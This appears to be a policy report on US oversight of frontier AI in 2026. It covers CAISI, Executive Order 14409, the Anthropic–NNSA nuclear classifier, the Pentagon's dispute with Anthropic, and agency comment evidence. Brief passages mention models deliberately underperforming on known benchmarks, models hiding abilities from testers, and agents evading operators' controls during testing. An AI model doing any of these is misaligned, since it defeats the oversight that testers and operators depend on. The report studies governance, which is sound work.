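The centre changed directors as often as it changed names. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. The White House removed him when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic explained the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times published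 as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned in July, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

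### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on testing the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. It requires them to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but does not mention CAISI.

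The agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. Under the framework, a participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

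The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. In the final version, a developer can refuse to take part without penalty, and the agencies may not use the testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. Developers still had reason to cooperate, as the government showed ten days later that it had other ways to apply pressure when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

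The order defines a covered model only by its cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside this definition, although the centre's own agreements with developers could still cover it.

A White House official told reporters in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that talks on the next steps were under way. Two months later, critics were still complaining that there was no public definition of a covered model and no public list of requirements for becoming a trusted partner. The benchmark may need to be secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but the reason for keeping the rules for choosing partners secret is less clear.

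### The halt to published assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models privately. In July, when the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

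The halt had at least one exception. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who ran it on their own machines could get around its safeguards. The assessment also tracked how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones.

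The American public could therefore read its government's opinion of a Chinese model's safeguards but not of a new American model's. The difference is defensible because anyone can test GLM-5.2, while a report on an unreleased model might expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But the centre gave scores in its 2024 reports without doing either.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre,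 so the White House was not simply taking control from Commerce.

The Associated Press followed this up in November in an article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, at the White House's request. The centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI. If an experienced specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 25 specialists, with nothing left for computing.

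### Why a developer might want a stronger tester

OpenAI sided with CAISI. In the week Trump signed the order, the company published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI and other companies also pressed administration officials to preserve CAISI's power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

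Lehane's two reasons suggest different motives. A company might want a capable tester to find real faults in its models, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. It might also want one because customers and foreign governments are more likely to trust a model that a competent agency has examined.

A company might equally want a tester it already has a good relationship with. CAISI fits because its agreements are voluntary and it has no power over releases. The alternative in June was a process led by the NSA. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. OpenAI published its blueprint just as that alternative appeared, so the timing fits both motives.

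These motives would lead a company to behave differently once a stronger tester threatened its interests. A company that cared mainly about testing capacity would support giving the same money and staff to the NSA instead. It would ask the centre to resume publishing reports on American models, including its own, and accept a law giving testers a right of access. It would also keep cooperating after a damaging result. A company that wanted a friendly overseer would back a bigger budget but oppose the rest. OpenAI reportedly asked for the centre to be kept and given resources and responsibilities, which a company with either motive would request.

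Companies had friendlier options than a government centre, which is some evidence against the more cynical reading. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an independent, industry-led overseer modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have promoted private evaluation firms, whose access a developer can limit or end. A government centre with a bigger budget would be harder to control than a contractor. But Altman's OpenAI supports both the centre and private evaluators, and a developer with several examiners can cite whichever gives the best report.

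The halt also does not look like capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since security officials stopped the reports while OpenAI was lobbying to protect the centre. The closest thing to opposing pressure from industry came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, who warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. Developers still gained something from the halt, whether or not they wanted it, because the government no longer published unflattering results about new American models.

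### What White House control could change

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have the centre's findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. The administration had just put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, made the broader objection that this treated the safety of models as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

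Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, since the centre had played little part in events over the summer. If a small office inside NIST finds a serious flaw, it may have nobody senior to tell, whereas the White House can act the same day.

Little time has passed in which to test either prediction. The budget had not visibly grown by November, but the centre had regained some standing. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents together with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that the June order had put above it. The practices deal with AI agents that act without instructions and get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include shutting the agent down, confirming that it is contained before work resumes, and notifying the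 government. Members of a NIST consortium's working group on AI agents commented on the practices. On 24 November the centre released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The centre still gives developers guidance about testing, although some coverage suggested it had gone silent. It has stopped telling the public how developers' models performed. No altered findings have come to light, but outsiders would have trouble spotting them in unpublished reports.

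Political control could also hurt a developer. An administration that is feuding with one company could act on that company's bad result and ignore the same result from rivals it favours. The removal of Burns gives this worry some basis. Published methods and scores would offer some protection, because a company could show that officials had treated it differently from a competitor with the same score.

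Some people in the administration say they want independent checks. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. In a September accord with the White House, the companies had already agreed to use such auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would then have. One answer is that a government agency can use classified knowledge of weapons, which a commercial auditor usually cannot, and does not depend on developers for future contracts.

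### Finding testers without a stake in the result

The people best able to test a new model have often worked for a company that makes one. Testing an AI agent takes more than checking its final answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake in the process, which testers would find only by examining every step. Developers do this kind of testing daily on models that nobody else has.

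Hiring from AI developers has risks. A former employee may own shares in the company, share its assumptions about which dangers matter, or hope to go back. The reward for silence in Dal Bó's model could be a well-paid job later. Other companies may also dislike showing an unreleased model to someone who recently worked for a competitor.

Officials who have never worked at an AI lab can have other interests or gaps in their knowledge. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's first two senior AI advisers, had made their careers in technology investment and were not specialists in testing models. Fall and Raman had solid scientific careers and no such obvious commercial stake, but leading a laboratory or an engineering school does not require knowing how a model might hide an ability from its testers.

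Conflict-of-interest rules could have dealt with Burns less drastically. The government might have required him to sell any Anthropic shares, leave decisions about Anthropic to a deputy for a year or two, and wait before taking another job in the industry. Leaving those decisions to a deputy would have been awkward for a director, because Anthropic is one of the five large developers that the centre tests, but Burns could still have overseen the other four. The White House instead seems to have removed him for having worked at one company, without announcing any rule that would also exclude people from OpenAI or Google.

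The best available answer seems to be a staff that mixes engineers from several labs, working under such rules, with people from universities and government laboratories. It would also help if the centre published how it ran each test, because outside experts could then notice if its staff had been lenient with a former employer.

### Proposals for outside checks and a legal basis

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among its federally funded research centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for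 the government under long-term agreements and already have secure buildings and technical staff. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services that outside assessors have checked.

This would separate the assessors from the companies, but not from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on the department's contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark was wrong. The assessments could also remain secret.

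Liu also proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the order gives developers a say in who gets it. Without public criteria, a developer could favour its best customers and nobody could prove it.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. At present, one administration can rename, redirect or close a centre that another created. A law would make closing it harder, but merely establishing the centre in law would not have prevented the halt in June. To prevent a similar halt, Congress would also have to require the centre to publish its assessments, with exceptions for real secrets, and set terms for appointing and dismissing its director.

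Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would go further on testing but give the centre a smaller role. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory before a covered model's release and after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review the models. Developers would have to hand over the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans.

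| | Order 14409 | Liu's proposals | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Dangers covered | Cyber | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological |
| Who assesses | Security agencies | Research centres, then agencies | NSA |
| Longest review | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Power over release | None | None | Developer must generally carry out NSA recommendations |

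If the government misses its deadline, the bill lets the developer release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default. A developer that wanted weak oversight could praise the bill in public and quietly lobby against the funding to carry it out. Budget requests would then be better evidence of a company's motives than its position on the bill.

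Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, while some lobby against a special AI committee that would take work from their own. Trump would probably veto compulsory reviews if he still holds the view he took in June. Committees do not need his signature to subpoena the assessments that the centre stopped publishing, although the White House could fight them over classified material.

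## A filter for nuclear weapons questions built with the US Energy Department

The government holds much of the knowledge an AI developer would need to judge whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and keeps it secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA tested Anthropic's model, Claude, and the two organizations then built a classifier to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. They announced the classifier in August 2025. Six months later, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led the Energy Department to review all its dealings with the company.

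### Building the filter without exchanging secrets

The partnership began in February 2024. That April, NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in such an environment. NNSA gives the company only general guidance and high-level scores, which Anthropic does not publish, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not run its own evaluations of nuclear risks.

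After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started work on the classifier. NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they worked within both constraints.

NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA's staff based the list on what they had learned from attacking Claude, but wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a real-time classifier.

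To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the right label. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle. This let NNSA correct mistakes without revealing the secrets behind its judgement or needing to see any real user's conversation.

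Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts sent by some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know about it.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

In the synthetic tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

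The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. These made up 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time, so the absence of false alarms in this test is weak evidence that they are rare.

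Even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless, because nearly all real questions about nuclear subjects are innocent. The share of flagged conversations that are dangerous is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

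Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them (an invented number) are dangerous. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of them.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

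In this example, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before half the flags are right. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic said the classifier still performed well, but gave no false-alarm rate for real conversations.

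Ten thousand false alarms may be tolerable if a flag only triggers another automatic check, but if a flag blocks the answer, thousands of students and engineers would lose legitimate help.

### Sharing with other developers

Anthropic offered its approach to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint that any developer could follow with NNSA. The forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but reports no other company using it. No other developer appears to have announced adopting the classifier or building its own with NNSA.

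The forum was exploring a different approach that didn't require secrets. In 2025 it paid for workshops that brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts, who had previously had little contact, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025). The workshops focused on protecting nuclear material from theft and nuclear plants from sabotage. The experts thought the main obstacle for a terrorist group was getting material, rather than knowledge. The forum therefore suggested that it might be better to focus on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on what AI models can do.

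The forum also hopes to design nuclear safety tests that use no classified information. Any developer could run such tests, whereas Anthropic's method requires NNSA to spend time with each company. But tests built only from public information could miss dangers that NNSA would recognize.

### Objections to the project

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the project as "security theater". In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

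However, a model could be dangerous without knowing any secrets. The experts at the forum's workshops worried most about models' ability to draw conclusions from huge amounts of public information. But they also saw nuclear material as the main obstacle, which supports Khlaaf's doubts about how much the filter achieves. NNSA's tests might show how much Claude would help a weapons builder, but without the results outsiders cannot tell whether Khlaaf is right. A filter that is cheap to run could still be worthwhile if it reduces risk only slightly, provided its false alarms do little harm.

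Outsiders also have little way to check the classifier. Anthropic built it and published the scores. NNSA confirmed the labels, which is a real check because its staff know more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic does. But NNSA also helped build the classifier and has an interest in its success. Independent experts with security clearances could repeat the tests on new prompts. Anthropic could also publish the false-alarm rate on real traffic without revealing anything about weapons.

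NNSA limited the risk of involving a private company in secret nuclear work by withholding its secrets and giving Anthropic only a list it had prepared for sharing. The commercial relationship is more troubling. The Energy Department also used Claude, which was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A department whose staff rely on a product has some reason to hope the product passes its safety tests, and a company can use a nuclear agency's cooperation to win other government customers.

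Still, the project doesn't look like regulatory capture. It produced no rule that Anthropic could have shaped in its own favour, and NNSA knew enough to reject the company's work. Governments usually have to trust a company's judgement of its own model, but here Anthropic had to trust the government's judgement of Anthropic's model.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down over limits on how the military could use Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

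On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The order also affected the nuclear partnership. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

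The outcome of that review is unclear. Unlike the February document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on nuclear risks, though it covers chemical and biological ones. Anthropic may have reorganized its reports, so the omission does not show that the partnership ended.

The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 5 March that it was a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of military contracts. Dario Amodei had said the label was for US adversaries and had never been applied to an American company. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). The Pentagon was thus treating Claude as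 both essential to national security and a danger to it.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts considered the same facts and reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
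| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording between the two laws explains much of the split. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that the narrower law requires a hostile motive or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the broader law has no such requirement, but the dissenting judge thought both laws require malice.

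Two of the government's complaints helped persuade the majority: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. This concern is serious, and a military customer can reasonably choose a supplier that accepts its terms. But the government could have bought from a competitor without declaring Anthropic a security risk. The appeals court, however, accepted the Pentagon's position that no less restrictive measure would work.

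The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model it supplied to the government after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most AI developers also train their own models and could send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. Under it,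 contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

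### Whether companies will share less

Although the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for sharing safety information, the case could make companies more cautious about what they tell officials. Anthropic's warning about its terms of use became evidence against it, as did Claude's refusals, even though Anthropic later fixed the refusals. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump then cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI in support of the Pentagon. A company lawyer who read these filings might advise engineers to put less in writing.

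The case also gives developers a reason to weaken safeguards like the nuclear classifier. One part of the government helped Anthropic detect worrying questions, while another used Claude's refusals to argue that it was unreliable. If a filter wrongly blocked a government weapons scientist, that mistake could count against the company under the appeals court's reasoning. A developer that depends on military contracts might therefore loosen its filters for every government user, or not build them.

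So far Anthropic does not seem to have stopped cooperating with the government. In May 2026, two months after the designation, it still had a testing agreement with the American centre, and its September system card reported embarrassing findings about its models. But Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and has many customers outside government. A smaller developer, or one that relied more on the Pentagon, might be less open.

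Companies might also respond by accepting the military's terms. Soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had wanted. Comparing the details of the two proposed contracts would show whether OpenAI had negotiated better or conceded more.

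Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that officials assure labs about how they would use safety reports. After this dispute, a promise from one agency may not be enough. NNSA could promise to use what it learned about Claude only to make the model safer, but that would not bind the Pentagon or stop the president from ordering every agency to drop the company. A law could offer stronger protection by barring agencies from excluding a supplier because of its voluntary safety disclosures. It would need an exception for evidence of a real threat, and the Pentagon would probably argue that the exception covered Anthropic.

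## Written comments to American agencies and the evidence they carry

Comments to federal agencies are usually public, unlike Anthropic's exchanges with NNSA, which were mostly secret. Anyone can check the evidence in a company's comment and compare what the company asked for with what the government then did. Businesses that comment on AI cite fewer sources than universities and civil society groups do, which counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research. But citation counts leave out much of what a developer knows.

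### Notice and comment

Federal agencies make most rules through a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them, and responds to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). The proposal and the comments go into a public file called the docket.

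Comments carry legal weight because a court can strike down a rule if the agency neglects its duty to respond to them. According to Levin (2025), courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself. Cultural Heritage Partners' *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) points out that an agency may drop a disputed provision because it cannot finish an adequate answer in time.

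A company may write its comments partly for a future court case. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent very long comments that seemed designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

Agencies can skip public comment in limited circumstances, such as when they have "good cause". In *Access Denied*, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted about 600 final rules from six science agencies in the Trump administration's first six months, and found that the agencies had skipped public comment for 182 of them. Some of those exceptions may have been lawful.

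An agency can also publish a request for information, often before it has drafted anything. Anyone may comment, but the agency does not usually have to respond to the comments, and if no rule follows, a court has nothing to strike down. The federal government has done much of its consultation on AI this way.

### What three developers asked for in 2025

The request for comments on the AI Action Plan is the largest example. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025. On 6 February, the White House science office asked for ideas on how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the request, holds 10,068 responses. The plan appeared on 23 July with more than 90 policy actions, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025).

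The table compares the plan with submissions from OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) and with Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exemption for companies that cooperate with federal testing | No request | Federal law overriding state laws on frontier models | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
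| Model testing | Voluntary, through one federal office | Keep the AI Safety Institute and expand testing | Voluntary; other countries accept American results | Guidelines from CAISI; research on evaluation |
| Exports | Remove limits on chips for more countries | Tighter chip controls | Lighter burden on American cloud companies | Promote exports of American AI |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work | No request | Protect training on copyrighted work | No heading on innovation covers it |
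| Electricity | New transmission lines, faster permits | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | New transmission lines, faster permits | Grid improvements, use of federal land |
| Economic data | No request | New survey questions about AI use | No request | Study AI's effect on jobs using existing surveys |

The companies and the plan agreed most closely on electricity and on getting federal agencies to use more AI. All three companies wanted to sell to the government, so more federal use of AI served their interests. But the administration had already made energy a priority, as Anthropic noted in its submission, and had announced its dislike of burdensome rules before any company commented, so agreement on these subjects is weak evidence that the comments changed the plan.

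OpenAI explicitly proposed that companies give the government knowledge and access in exchange for relief from hundreds of state bills. A footnote conceded that overriding state law would require an act of Congress. The federal AI Action Plan did less than OpenAI and Google wanted. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), agencies should limit some funding where a state's rules might make it less effective, but should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

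Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but that the country still needed strict export controls and transparency standards. A company has some reason to tell customers and investors that the White House listened to it. The plan's study of AI and jobs does resemble Anthropic's proposal, but any labour economist might have suggested either. The two also differ, since Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask new questions and the plan relied on data that agencies already collected.

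The plan also included measures that none of the three had requested. It required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also restricted developers by requiring agencies to buy language models only from those that kept their models free of "top-down ideological bias".

Tracing influence is harder still because OpenAI and Google both stated that the government could reuse their text without attribution. An official could have copied a paragraph into the plan without citing the source. Drafts from before and after the comments arrived, along with meeting records, would be much better evidence than a comparison of the final documents.

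A company's own submission may not contain everything it wants, either. Anthropic made no copyright request in its own name, but it belonged to AI Progress, a coalition that also included OpenAI and Google. The coalition sent a separate comment stressing the value of existing copyright law to AI (AI Progress, 2025).

### Counting the evidence in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026 by four researchers at the University of Washington, examined the sources that commenters cite. The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI terms and chose 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They collected 13,698 comments, including 146 obtained through freedom of information requests.

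They then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, extra attachments and near-identical comments from organized campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to extract the citations. They wrote separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and checked the results against 101 comments that people had marked up. About 80% of the links and footnotes that the model extracted were real citations, and it found slightly more than 80% of those that people had marked. The researchers used simple rules to sort most citations into research, law, government material and websites. They had Claude Opus 5 search the web to classify the rest, and kept only the answers it labelled high-confidence. In a check of 623 of those answers, 620 were correct.

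Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression that separates the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the comment. In simplified form:

ln(expected citations) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × (ln(words) − average ln(words))

Here b is zero for businesses, 0.842 for civil society groups and 0.876 for universities. For a business comment of typical length, the last term is zero, so the expected number of citations is e^1.389, or about 4.0. For a university comment of the same length, it is e^(1.389 + 0.876), or about 9.6. The full model also accounts for differences between individual organizations and between dockets.

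| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Ratio to business (95% interval) | Research citations, ratio to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 0.61 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 1.13 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 5.57 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 3.39 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 8.16 |

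The paper's text gives the university figure for research as 7.84 instead of 8.16, which does not affect the conclusion. The coefficient for length implies that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by 2^1.261, or about 2.4. A business would therefore have to write about twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

Extraction errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the software had missed a fifth of business citations and none from universities, the true business figure would be 5.0 and universities would still cite nearly twice as many. More puzzlingly, one of the paper's regression tables lists 26 dockets instead of 40, without explanation.

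Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did, and government sources 2.3 times as often. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which a company sends an informal comment while its association makes the legal case. The low figure for businesses therefore understates how much evidence industry as a whole submits.

Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. After the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organizations, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. Citing preprints is normal in a fast-moving field, and 43.5% of those cited had since appeared in a peer-reviewed publication.

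Commenters often cited their own organizations. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for about 55% of all self-citations, including links to their own websites. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study. In the results, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research.

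### Why the count does not rule out capture

If businesses were using comments to capture agencies through information, the researchers would have expected them to submit more technical evidence than other commenters. Businesses submitted less, so the study found little support for capture through comments alone. The researchers add that industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

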